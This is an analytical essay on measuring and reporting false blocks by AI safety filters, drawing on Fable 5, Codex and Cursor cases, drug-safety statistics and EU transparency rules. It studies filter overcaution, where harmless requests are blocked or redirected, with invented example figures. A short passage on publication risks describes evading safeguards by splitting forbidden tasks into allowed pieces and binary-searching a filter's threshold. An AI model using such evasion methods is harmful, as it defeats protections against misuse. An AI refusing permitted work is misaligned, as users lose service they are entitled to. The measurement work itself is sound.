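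The original block should not count towards $k$ or $n$, because nobody would have run the test without it. If the true block probability is 0.1%, a tester who sends 20 replays and adds the original block will report a rate of about 4.9% on average. Testers should also fix the number of attempts in advance. A tester who stops at the first new block and reports "1 in $n$" will report a rate of 4.7% on average when the true probability is 1%.

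| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks and attempts | 3 of 20, original block excluded | Allows others to calculate an interval |
| Time span | 3 to 5 November, at different hours | Load and software change over time |
| Account | The user's own, with no special access | Filters may treat accounts differently |
| Client and version | Claude Code 2.1.239, one automatic retry | Retries can hide blocks |
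| Model and settings | Model name, and the seed if there is one | Settings can change the answer that the filter reads |
| Full context | System prompt, tools, memory, files, date | The filter reads more than the typed message |
| Request identifiers | All 20, including those that passed | The provider can look up the scores |
| Type of block | Category, and whether any output arrived | Different filters may be responsible |
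| Filter version | Added by the provider from its logs | An update can end or start a block |

The Cursor report contained several of these items, including a request identifier, the editor's version, two model names and the full typed prompt. It did not give the number of attempts or the period they covered. On its form, Cursor asks users to supply the identifier "with privacy disabled", presumably so staff can look up the request. The lookup matters because a code editor usually sends instructions and files along with the typed prompt, so pasting the prompt into another program would not recreate the request.

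Users can rarely find the filter version themselves. A provider could include a version code in every response, much as OpenAI once did for its models with `system_fingerprint`. The code would show whether the same filter version checked two attempts, without revealing the filter's rules.

For an AI agent, the record should contain the exact request at the step where the block occurred, because rerunning the task may produce different steps. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function, and in two of them, changing only the arrangement of the batch changed the call. A different call returns different data, which changes the context the filter reads at every later step.

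### Why another account is a different test

A colleague who sends the same text from another account may not be testing the same filter. Anthropic says its work to reduce false blocks includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but does not say what the signals are or how they affect the result. If the signals changed the threshold, a provider might block scores above 0.500 for new accounts and above 0.510 for trusted ones. With noise of 0.001, a request that scores 0.505 would be blocked almost every time on a new account and almost never on a trusted one. A support engineer with a trusted account would see it pass and might tell the user the problem was gone.

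Members of Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences face fewer restrictions on some models, so the same request may get a different result on another account. The filter's input also includes the memory that the model has stored about a user. A new account has no such memory, so even an exact copy of the conversation may give the filter different input.

Testing from both accounts can show whether the account affects blocking. The tester sends the same full context from each account the same number of times, alternating between them so that both face similar conditions. If the filter blocks 8 of 10 attempts on the user's account and none of 10 on the other, that is strong evidence that the account matters, because a gap this extreme would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests. A result of 1 in 10 against 0 in 10 would be no evidence of a difference.

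Replaying a request hundreds of times can itself affect the account. OpenAI could suspend it, for example, because 299 copies of an already flagged request could look suspicious. An outside tester should therefore make only a few attempts or agree on the test with the provider first. The provider can replay the request internally as often as it likes, as long as it applies the trust signals that the user's account had when the block occurred.

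## What user bug reports can and cannot show

Public complaints about false blocks are poor evidence of how often a filter goes wrong, though readers often treat them as such. Most do not include counts, and a very large service will attract complaints even if its filter is good.

Suppose a provider receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its filter blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If one false block in 1,000 leads to a public complaint, about five complaints will appear each day, and the chance of a day without any is under 1%. A filter with a hundredth as many false blocks would still lead to about one complaint every 20 days.

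### Why reports give no rate

If a service receives $N$ harmless requests a day, its filter blocks a share $B$ of them, and users report a share $r$ of those blocks, then

$$\text{expected reports per day} = N \times B \times r$$

Outsiders see only the number of reports. With 10 million requests a day, very different filters could produce the same five reports:

| False-block rate | False blocks per day | Share that users report | Reports per day |
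|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The provider can work out the reporting share (the share of false blocks that users report) because it knows how many requests its filter blocked, and an audit sample gives the share of those blocks that were false. If it tracks the reporting share from week to week, it can tell whether an increase in reports comes from the filter or from users being more willing to complain.

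Users also report some kinds of block more than others. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 daily blocks are absurd, such as a refused cake recipe, and users report 2% of these but only 0.05% of the rest. The absurd cases would make up 29% of the reports but only 1% of the blocks. Journalists then pick the most striking reports, which makes absurd blocks seem even more common. Intermittent blocks are underreported, because users who get through on a retry seldom write in.

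Users cannot report a block they do not notice. Until mid-June 2026, they had no way to identify individual cases of Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development. In an announcement quoted by Willison, Anthropic's developer account promised that users would see a model switch "every time it happens", so reports of such switches could only rise from zero. Anthropic also broadened the safeguard when making it visible, so a count of reports would mix a real increase in blocks with a change in what users could see.

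A user who has turned off automatic model switching has to edit a blocked message or send it to another model by hand, according to Anthropic's help page. That user is probably more likely to complain than one who gets an answer with a small label.

Publicity can quickly change the share of false blocks that users report. If a news story raises it from 0.1% to 1%, five reports a day become 50, even if the filter hasn't changed. Advice to users can have the same effect. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Vaughan urges developers to send feedback after every false block, arguing that the volume of feedback influences which problems OpenAI fixes first.

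Filters and publicity often change at the same time. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere after the model returned in July 2026. An increase in false blocks probably caused some of these complaints, because Anthropic had just added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. But the relaunch also brought back many users at once and put the model in the news, and the complaints alone cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

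Asking each person when the block happened can help distinguish the effects of a filter change from those of publicity. Blocks caused by the change happened after it, whereas publicity also brings in reports of older blocks.

### What reports do show

A single report can prove that a failure exists if someone can check it. Before relaunching Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to one report of a way around the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could test the technique itself, so it did not need to know how many people had used it.

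A report of a false block is similarly useful if the provider can find the request in its log. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a thread on the Cursor forum, a user reported usage-policy errors after asking for trivial edits, such as changing a flag from true to false. The user gave the steps and a request identifier, which is enough for Anthropic to look up the filter's verdict and the full context. The user also wrote that the same prompt produced the error "with increasing frequency" but that Cursor still worked some of the time, which suggests an intermittent block.

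The thread can't support much more than that. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so "increasing frequency" could mean a rise from one error in ten attempts to three in ten, which could easily happen by chance. The user also entered the model as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", which names two different versions. Cursor's forum already had a topic on the same error, so other users had probably seen it too.

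What several reports have in common can suggest a cause. Vaughan lists words that appear to set off OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier in ordinary programming, including "token", "authorization" and "HMAC" (a method of checking that a message is genuine). However, a list drawn only from blocked sessions doesn't show how often the same words appear in sessions that pass. If 90% of blocked sessions contain "token", the word looks like a trigger, but if 88% of the coding sessions that pass also contain it, it raises the odds of a block by only about 2%.

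rentierdigital.xyz, a personal blog, makes a similar claim about Claude. Its writer thinks the classifier simply matches words, and reports that long-form writing never sets it off. There is some evidence against pure word-matching. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5's filter blocked none of 15 exam questions about computer security, even though such questions are full of the field's vocabulary. The testers suggest that the filter may look for code and practical operations rather than concepts. The sample was small, however, and the filter may have changed between the two accounts.

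Reports can also help show when a change happened, but only if they are dated. An undated screenshot of the blocked question "What is protein?" could mislead readers for months, even though Understanding AI got a normal answer to the same question within days.

### The "hello" report of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 launched, Mike Famulare reported in Claude Code's public GitHub tracker (issue #66657) that Fable 5 switched models even after a bare "hello!" In the passage Claburn quotes, Famulare adds that the model had not yet read any files, code or tool results.

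The number of sessions comes from *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by the software company hyrax.dev. The post reports that the filter fired on a bare "hello" in six consecutive sessions. This does not exactly match the quoted passage, which mentions just one session with only that word. The passage's phrase "essentially every session" also allows for exceptions.

If the filter blocked six sessions out of six, the lower limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the block probability on that account is $0.025^{1/6}$, or 54%. Leaving out the first session, since it may have prompted the other five, lowers the limit to 48%. If there was also a seventh session that passed, six blocks in seven give a limit of 42%. All three limits are far above the average Anthropic gave at launch, which was less than 5% of sessions.

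#### Could it have been luck?

These intervals are calculated as if Famulare's account had been chosen in advance, but it came to public attention because of the streak. Claburn puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million, and in a group that large, someone will have a very unlikely streak by chance.

If every session had an independent 5% chance of a block, the chance of six blocks in six sessions would be 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million. Among 18 to 30 million users with six sessions each, the expected number with such a streak would be about 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance that at least one user had one would be 24% to 37%.

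If each user had 20 sessions instead, the streak could start at many different points, and about four to seven users would have one. However, only some of these users had tried Fable 5 by the time of the report. The 5% figure is also an upper limit on an average that includes sessions about biology and hacking, so a session containing only a greeting should be much less likely to be blocked. At a 1% chance of a block per session, the expected number of users with six blocks in six sessions would be at most 0.00003.

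A streak of blocks can also occur because something about the account causes a block every time. Suppose this is true of only one account in a million. Among 18 to 30 million users, 18 to 30 would then have six blocks in six sessions for that reason, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 by chance. A randomly chosen person with such a streak would be 64 times as likely to have a persistent problem as to have been unlucky. With 20 sessions per user, that ratio falls to about 4.5, because more people would have six blocks in a row by chance.

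A few new sessions would settle the question. If Famulare had started three more and the filter had blocked them all, that would happen by chance only once in 8,000 times, and the odds would rise from 4.5 to 1 to about 36,000 to 1. The size of the user population would no longer matter, because nobody chose the account based on the results of the new sessions.

#### The tool names

According to hyrax.dev, Famulare concluded that the blocks occurred because the classifier was scoring the material that Claude Code sends with every request, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and the names of connected MCP servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to link a model to outside data and tools.) One of his servers was named `IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections`, which a classifier designed to detect biological weapons content could plausibly react to.

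This explanation fits the other facts. The name would have been in the request even though Famulare typed only one word and the model had not used any tools. It would also recur in every session on his machine, which would explain the streak, and most other users would not have it. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Register that the company had made its safeguards too strict, but this does not confirm that the tool names were the cause.

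A simple experiment could test whether the connected servers' tool names cause the false blocks. The tester starts five sessions with the servers connected and five without, in alternating order, and types "hello!" in each. If the tool names were irrelevant and the filter blocked exactly five of the ten sessions, the chance that these would be the five with servers is one in 252. Renaming the servers while keeping everything else the same would then show whether the names themselves trigger the block.

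Other greeting reports may have a different cause. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes issue #66587, in which a developer typed "hi", received a greeting from Fable 5, and only then saw the filter switch models. Famulare attributes the switch to the input classifier. The article adds that several users reproduced the "hi" block, but it gives no count of failed attempts. If 100 readers typed "hi" and the filter blocked 5% of them at random, about five could truthfully report that they had reproduced the problem.

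### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Drug regulators have relied on this kind of evidence since the 1960s. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects of medicines already on sale, but a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

Drug regulators usually cannot calculate from such reports how common a symptom is among people who take a drug, so they look for symptoms that make up a larger share of the drug's reports than expected. If nausea makes up 5% of reports about most drugs but 30% of reports about one, that drug deserves a closer look. This method, called disproportionality analysis, uses the other complaints about a drug as a substitute for the unknown number of people who took it.

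A provider could do the same with its bug tracker, which has many other complaints for comparison. GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one sequence, and two of the Fable 5 issues that Claburn lists, #66587 and #67062, are 475 numbers apart.

#### The proportional reporting ratio

Suppose a provider wants to test the tool-name explanation and has 2,040 bug reports that list the user's connected tools. The numbers here are invented.

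| | Report of a false block | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-science tools connected | 12 ($a$) | 28 ($b$) | 40 |
| No such tools | 120 ($c$) | 1,880 ($d$) | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of false-block reports in the two rows:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{12/40}{120/2000} = \frac{30\%}{6\%} = 5$$

The 95% interval comes from the standard error of the logarithm:

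$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac1a - \frac1{a+b} + \frac1c - \frac1{c+d}} = 0.257$$

Dividing and multiplying 5 by $e^{1.96 \times 0.257}$, or 1.66, gives an interval of 3.0 to 8.3. Stephen Evans and colleagues, who described the method for drug reports in 2001, suggested investigating a combination if it has at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. The example has 12 cases and a chi-square of about 37, so it easily qualifies.

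A PRR of 5 does not mean that people with life-science tools are five times as likely to be blocked. To see what it does measure, let $M$ be the number of users in a group, $r$ the share of their problems that they report, $f$ the number of false blocks per user and $o$ the number of other problems per user. The first row then contains $a = M_1 r_1 f_1$ and $b = M_1 r_1 o_1$, and the second has the same form. In the ratio of $a/b$ to $c/d$, the unknown group sizes and reporting shares cancel out:

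$$\frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{f_1}{f_2} \times \frac{o_2}{o_1}$$

This version is called the reporting odds ratio and equals 6.7 in the example. It estimates the first group's number of false blocks per user divided by the second group's. For this estimate to hold, other problems must be equally common in both groups, and users in each group must report false blocks as readily as other problems.

#### How the ratio goes wrong

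Publicity breaks the second assumption. Suppose a news story blames life-science tools for the blocks, and people who use such tools begin to report three times as many of their false blocks as before. The filter has not changed, but the PRR nearly doubles. Other distortions can hide a real pattern:

| What happens | False-block reports, tools connected | False-block reports, no such tools | PRR |
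|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 12 of 40 | 120 of 2,000 | 5.0 |
| A news story triples the first group's block reports | 36 of 64 | 120 of 2,000 | 9.4 |
| The 12 reports turn out to come from 4 people | 4 of 32 | 120 of 2,000 | 2.1 |
| An unrelated fault adds 600 block reports from other users | 12 of 40 | 720 of 2,600 | 1.1 |

With the duplicates removed, the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.3, so the data no longer rule out chance. The last row shows a problem that drug-safety specialists call masking. A provider that screened its reports during a general surge in false blocks could miss a specific fault.

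The groups may also differ in more than their tool names. People who connect epidemiology databases ask more questions about disease, and the filter may react to those questions. Limiting the comparison to sessions with only a greeting would help, though few reports would remain. Testing many features at once also produces chance associations. Of 200 irrelevant tool names tested at the 5% level, about ten will look suspicious.

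Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, then look for confirmation from a study with a known denominator. In 1999, US health authorities recommended suspending use of a new rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, because of 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Researchers then compared infants who had had the obstruction with similar infants who had not. They confirmed the link and estimated roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants, a rate that could not have been calculated from the 15 reports alone.

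A provider can run its confirming study much faster by drawing random sessions from its log, some with life-science tools and some without, and comparing how often the filter blocked a greeting. It would know what to look for from the bug reports and could calculate the rate from the log.

### When internal tests missed what users had reported

User reports can be correct even when the provider's own tests find nothing. Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes such a case. It concerns the quality of the model's answers rather than blocks, but the investigators also had many vague complaints about a fault they could not reproduce.

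Users had complained since early March that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Period | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model thinks | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
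| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 to April 20 | Users of three recent models |

The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic writes that at first it could hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues". To separate the three causes, an investigator would need to sort the reports by date, version and type of session, not just count them.

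The deletion bug was particularly hard to find. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program also cleared it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product did not catch the bug.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

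The main weakness was what the tests covered, not how many there were. If no test session includes an hour's break, running more sessions won't reveal this bug. Internal tests can miss a false block that depends on an unusual tool name or a long memory file for the same reason.

The third fault went undetected at first because the initial tests were too narrow. Anthropic had tried the instruction to write shorter answers for several weeks without seeing a problem. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. The company withdrew the instruction immediately.

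Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback through the program or posting "specific, reproducible examples." It also promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to more gradually introduce changes that might reduce quality.

One case cannot show how often users are right. Anthropic wrote a post-mortem because it found faults. When a company investigates complaints and finds nothing wrong, it has little to publish, so those cases are much less visible.

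### The Codex reports of July 2026

Reports can be especially useful when they begin right after a release. According to Vaughan, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex on July 9, 2026 with new instructions for Guardian, an AI reviewer that checks a coding agent's proposed actions. Guardian then began to misclassify ordinary work as attacks. For example, it treated `git push`, the standard command for uploading code, as data theft even when the destination was the developer's own private repository.

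OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later, in version 0.144.2. In the changelog entry that Vaughan quotes, OpenAI wrote that it did so "after rolling back a prompting regression". This is strong evidence of a real fault, because OpenAI identified the change and reversed it.

The evidence for the details is weaker. The quoted entry does not mention `git push` or false alarms. Vaughan cites the release notes for version 0.144.0 to support the `git push` example, but release notes are an unlikely source for a description of that version's own failures. Vaughan also does not link the example to a specific user report. The article does not give the number of actions checked, so the false-alarm rate could have been 1% or 50%.

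Vaughan combines this episode with complaints about a different system, OpenAI's cyber-risk classifier, which can hide a response or send the request to a weaker model. He counts at least ten substantive reports of false blocks by that classifier between April and July and cites eight by issue number. Several came from people who defend computer systems for a living and whose vocabulary overlaps with attackers'.

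The Guardian rollback does not confirm these other complaints, because they involve another filter and several predate version 0.144.0. Ten reports are also weak evidence of how often the blocks happened. The lowest and highest issue numbers that Vaughan cites, #12171 and #32468, are about 20,300 apart, so these complaints were a tiny part of the tracker. The blocks may have been rare, or most developers may have switched tools without reporting them.

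A paired comparison of the old and new instructions on the same recorded actions could have exposed the problem before any user saw it.

### A scale of evidence

The right response to a report depends on how much it establishes. The table orders the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot or post without an identifier | Somebody probably saw a block | Ask for the request identifier, the date and the full context |
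| A report with a request identifier, such as the Cursor thread | A particular block that the provider can confirm | Look up the score, compare the request with the policy, and replay it |
| Several independent reports with a shared feature or start date | A possible cause | Search the log for that feature and review recent changes |
| A past count with a denominator, such as six sessions out of six | A high block probability, unless the streak was luck | Run a fresh test on the same account |
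| A controlled comparison, such as sessions with and without a tool name | The cause of the block | Fix the cause and look for other affected users |
| A prospective k-of-n test, with the number of attempts fixed in advance | A block probability with a valid interval | Decide whether to close the report |

In the third row, it matters whether the reports are independent. Five posts that repeat one screenshot count as one report, and people who tried a prompt because they read about it in an article are not independent of that article. Reports from before the publicity are stronger evidence.

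A provider need not reach the bottom of the table before it acts. If $P$ is the probability that a recent change caused the fault, $L$ the harm from leaving the change in place and $C$ the cost of undoing it, then undoing it makes sense when

$$P \times L > C$$

Suppose an instruction, if faulty, would waste 1,000 hours of users' time before a full investigation ended, and withdrawing it would do as much harm as wasting 10 hours. The provider should withdraw it if the chance that it is at fault exceeds 1%. A few reports that all begin on the release date could easily raise the chance above 1%.

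Loosening a filter against biological weapons is different because $C$ includes the harm from dangerous requests that the filter would no longer stop. A provider may reasonably wait for a controlled comparison before it loosens such a filter for everyone. In the meantime, it can help the person who reported the problem. For example, if a harmless tool name causes the block, support staff can suggest renaming the tool.

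A prospective test can also show whether a fix worked. Even if a greeting that the filter used to block every time gets through 20 times in a row, though, the block probability could still be as high as 17%. The result applies only to that account and that greeting, so the provider has to search its log to find out how many other accounts have the same problem.

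## What a published false-block figure should state

Other people can check a false-block rate only if they know how the provider counted the blocks and decided which ones were false. Most of this information is already in the provider's logs. The template below lists what to report, with an example from an imaginary provider.

### A reporting template

All numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

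| Field | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The document that decides which requests are allowed, and its date | Usage rules of 1 October 2026 |
| Filter | Version, and any change during the period | Version 14, unchanged |
| Dates | First and last day | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Product | Model, apps and types of block | Main model in the app and API; refusals, cut-offs and model switches |
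| Unit | What counts as one case | First attempts only, without automatic retries or turns sent straight to the fallback model |
| Population | Whose requests count, and who is left out | All traffic except customers whose data the provider does not keep (8% of requests) |
| Counts | Requests and blocks | 20,000,000 requests, 10,000 blocks (0.05%) |
| Audit | How the provider chose and labelled the blocks | 1,000 random blocks; 720 false, 280 not false (40 of them unclear); reviewers 95% accurate on 200 test cases |
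| Clustering | How many independent cases the sample contains | 800 conversations, design effect 1.3 |
| Result | False-block rate with a 95% interval | 0.037% of requests (0.035% to 0.039%) |
| Persistence | What happened on replay | Of the 720 false blocks, 600 recurred in at least nine of ten replays |
| Reach | How widely the blocks were spread | 6,500 of 2 million sessions had a block; 0.1% of accounts had 31% of all blocks |
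| Detection | Share of harmful test requests caught by the same version | 96% of 2,000 |

A reader can recalculate the result from the other rows. The reviewers judged 72% of the blocks to be false. If they are right 95% of the time on both false and correct blocks, the Rogan–Gladen correction raises this to (0.72 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 74.4%. That is 7,440 of the 10,000 blocks, or 0.037% of requests.

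After accounting for the design effect, the 1,000 audited blocks are equivalent to about 769 independent ones. The resulting Wilson interval is 68.7% to 75.1% before the correction and 70.8% to 77.8% after it. The interval includes only the uncertainty from sampling blocks for the audit, because the provider counted every request in the population. It describes November and would be too narrow as a forecast for December. If all 40 unclear blocks were false, the estimate would rise to 0.039%.

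The detection row shows whether a low false-block rate came at the cost of missing harmful requests.

The report also needs a breakdown by subject. These numbers are invented too:

| Subject | Requests | Blocks | Estimated false blocks | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat and writing | 12,000,000 | 800 | 750 | 0.006% |
| Coding | 7,000,000 | 2,700 | 2,490 | 0.036% |
| Computer security | 600,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 0.33% |
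| Biology and medicine | 400,000 | 3,000 | 2,200 | 0.55% |

A biologist using this service would be falsely blocked about 15 times as often as the average suggests. The same table broken down by user group, such as new accounts, business customers and members of verification programmes, would show whether the filter falsely blocks some groups more often than others. Each row should have its own interval, because only about 80 of the 1,000 audited blocks would come from general chat.

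The policy row has to name the document that the report's reviewers used, because that choice can change the result more than any of the statistics. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows people to test the security of systems they own or have permission to test, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 redirect penetration testing to a weaker model. A block of an authorised penetration test is therefore false under the usage policy but correct under the rules for the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges this gap when it tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

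### How current disclosures compare

In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports how often the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model refused 0% of the prompts through the API and 0.34% (± 0.06%) on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt.

Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results are not false-block rates for the filter. If the cyber classifier blocked a programmer's harmless request, the tests would not record it.

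Anthropic gives margins of error but no number of prompts alongside the results, and refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 system card for most of the method. The margin allows a rough estimate of the sample size. If ± 0.06% is a 95% margin and the responses are independent, the Claude.ai test had about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.0034 \times 0.9966}{0.0006^2} \approx 36{,}000$$

responses. If it is one standard error, the test had about 9,400.

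The sample size matters most for the 0%, which is reported without a margin of error. If the API test was the same size, the upper limit by the rule of three is 0.008% for 36,000 responses and 0.03% for 9,400. If the 36,000 responses came from the same prompts in seven languages, and the model treated all translations alike, there were about 5,200 independent prompts and the limit is 0.06%. Stating the number of distinct prompts would show which limit applies.

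The same system card describes two tests of the filter itself. For the first, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. This test comes much closer to meeting the template because it uses real traffic. However, people who use Fable for security work may ask different questions from those who use Opus, and the language model that picked the sessions may make the same mistakes as the filter.

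For the second test, on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes, apparently conversations that the probes had flagged. Such a sample excludes harmless requests that the probes did not flag, so its block rate does not apply to vulnerability work in general. Anthropic warns that the small difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in this test is probably noise.

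In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the 60% reduction for these cyber safeguards both as a drop in false positives and as a drop in interventions per session in Claude Code. Both descriptions can be right only if correct blocks also fell by about 60% or were a negligible share of all interventions.

The definition of a false positive also varies. The announcement defines it as a flag on benign content, while the system card defines it as a block of a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". Blocking a harmless penetration test counts as a false positive under the first definition but not the second.

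OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding refusals of harmless ones. A Pareto improvement means that at least one of the two got better and neither got worse. The term would apply whether refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 1.9% or from 2% to 0.2%.

A report also has to name the system it tested. OpenAI's `not_overrefuse` measure uses an automatic grader to check whether a model complied with a benign request. But OpenAI protects Astra with several layers, including refusals trained into the model and separate classifiers around it. Even if the model complied with every benign request in a test, a classifier could still block a user's benign request.

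Of Anthropic's filter figures, the 0.38-point increase in refusals from the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers study fits the template best, because the study reports its sample size of 5,000 conversations.

### A billing rule based on unpublished rates

Anthropic already uses measurements of false blocks to decide which requests it charges for when the filter blocks them before any output.

Anthropic's two explanations of the rule differ. The developer guide refers to categories with "low volumes of false positives", while *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* refers to those where false-positive "rates are lowest". These can be different categories. In the invented table above, computer security has fewer false blocks than coding but a rate nine times as high.

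Describing false-positive rates as "lowest" doesn't show how high they are. If the rates in five categories were 10%, 12%, 15%, 30% and 40%, the first three would be the lowest. The denominator is also missing, so the rate could be a share of blocks or of harmless requests.

A published figure should also state how it defines a false positive. Anthropic warns that Fable models redirect a large fraction of dual-use biology queries, including drug design, and does not recommend them for professional biology research. If the company counts those redirections as correct, its false-positive rate for biology could be very low even though many honest researchers pay for blocked requests.

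Charges for individual blocked requests are small but can add up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked biology request with 50,000 tokens of context costs $0.40 before caching discounts. A cybersecurity request of the same length costs nothing if the filter blocks it before any output. In both cases, the fallback model's answer costs extra.

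Anthropic charges for blocked prompts to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge makes probing only slightly more expensive, since 100,000 blocked prompts of 500 tokens each would cost an attacker $400.

Anthropic says the list of billed categories may change as it continues to measure them, so it must have some estimate for each. This weakens any claim that per-category rates are too hard to produce. Publishing those estimates with their counts and definitions would let customers judge whether the charges are fair.

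### The European duty to report error rates

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires social media platforms to describe any automated moderation, state its precise purposes, and report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that the law's wording on accuracy allows deficient reporting. The law doesn't specify what data a platform should use to measure accuracy or who decides the correct answers. Literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is also a poor measure when one outcome is far more common than the other.

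The invented report shows how poor a measure accuracy is. If the filter's 2,560 correct blocks are 96% of all harmful requests, about 2,670 of the 20 million requests were harmful. The filter made 7,440 false blocks and missed about 110 harmful requests, so 99.96% of its decisions were correct. A filter that never blocked anything would make about 2,670 errors and be correct 99.99% of the time.

Two other numbers are much more informative. Precision, the share of blocks that were correct, is 26%, and recall, the share of harmful requests the filter caught, is 96%. A provider could casually call any of the three "accuracy".

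The European Commission adopted a common template for DSA transparency reports in November 2024, after that paper. Even when two platforms use it, their error rates are comparable only if both drew and labelled their samples the same way.

Platforms also have to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Reversals need no separate audit, but they are not a reliable measure of the error rate. Suppose users in the invented example complained about 100 of the 10,000 blocks and the provider reversed 80. Reversals would be 0.8% of blocks, although the audit found that 74% were false. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, which draws on figures released by Meta, makes the broader point that counts of a system's own actions cannot be used to measure its mistakes. Measuring them requires someone to judge whether the decisions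 were right.

The duty may not cover a chatbot's safety filter. Article 15 applies to intermediary services, broadly, services that transmit or store information their users supply. A chatbot generates its own answers, so a provider could argue that blocking one is not moderation of a user's content. A regulator could reply that the filter also checks prompts and uploaded files, which come from users. The regulator's argument is stronger for a service that lets people publish or share their conversations.

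The DSA is still a useful precedent because lawmakers accepted that platforms can publish error rates without making moderation useless. A similar rule for AI filters would need to specify the unit, the policy and the audit method. Otherwise, providers could comply by publishing only a figure like 99.96%.

### Objections to publication

**Attackers could use the figures.** Someone trying to get past a filter would like to know its threshold and which subjects it screens less closely. Anthropic used a related argument for its hidden restriction on AI development work, but in the statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic called hiding the restriction "the wrong tradeoff".

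An attacker learns much less from an average rate than from the filter's own responses. With 500 versions of a request, ranging gradually from harmless to harmful, an attacker can find where the blocks begin in nine attempts by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. Anthropic assumes that attackers have this kind of feedback. In its internal robustness test, a simulated attacker can call the model up to 400 times and learns when the filter has blocked a request.

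Human testers at Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the task. In 10 of their 11 reported partial successes, they had split a forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, which a published false-block rate would not have helped them do.

A provider should not publish the filter's scores, the exact prompts near the threshold or detection rates for narrow techniques. If it resends correctly blocked requests as a test, it should keep the results private too, because attackers could use them to learn how often resending a harmful request works. Figures grouped by broad subject and published after a delay of a month or two would still give customers most of what they need.

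**Audits require people to read private conversations.** The loss of privacy is real, but the sample can be small. Reading 1,000 blocked requests at five minutes each takes about 83 hours and exposes one in 20,000 of the invented provider's requests. Anthropic's tests on sampled traffic suggest a partial alternative: a language model labels the conversations, and staff see only totals. People would still have to check some of the model's labels, perhaps using conversations from users who had agreed to this.

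Business customers could also audit their own blocks. Anthropic planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Under this arrangement, customers keep the data in cloud storage they control and by default do any human review themselves. Their staff could label a random sample of blocks using the provider's written rules and send the provider only the counts. The sample should include test cases with known answers to check the staff's labels.

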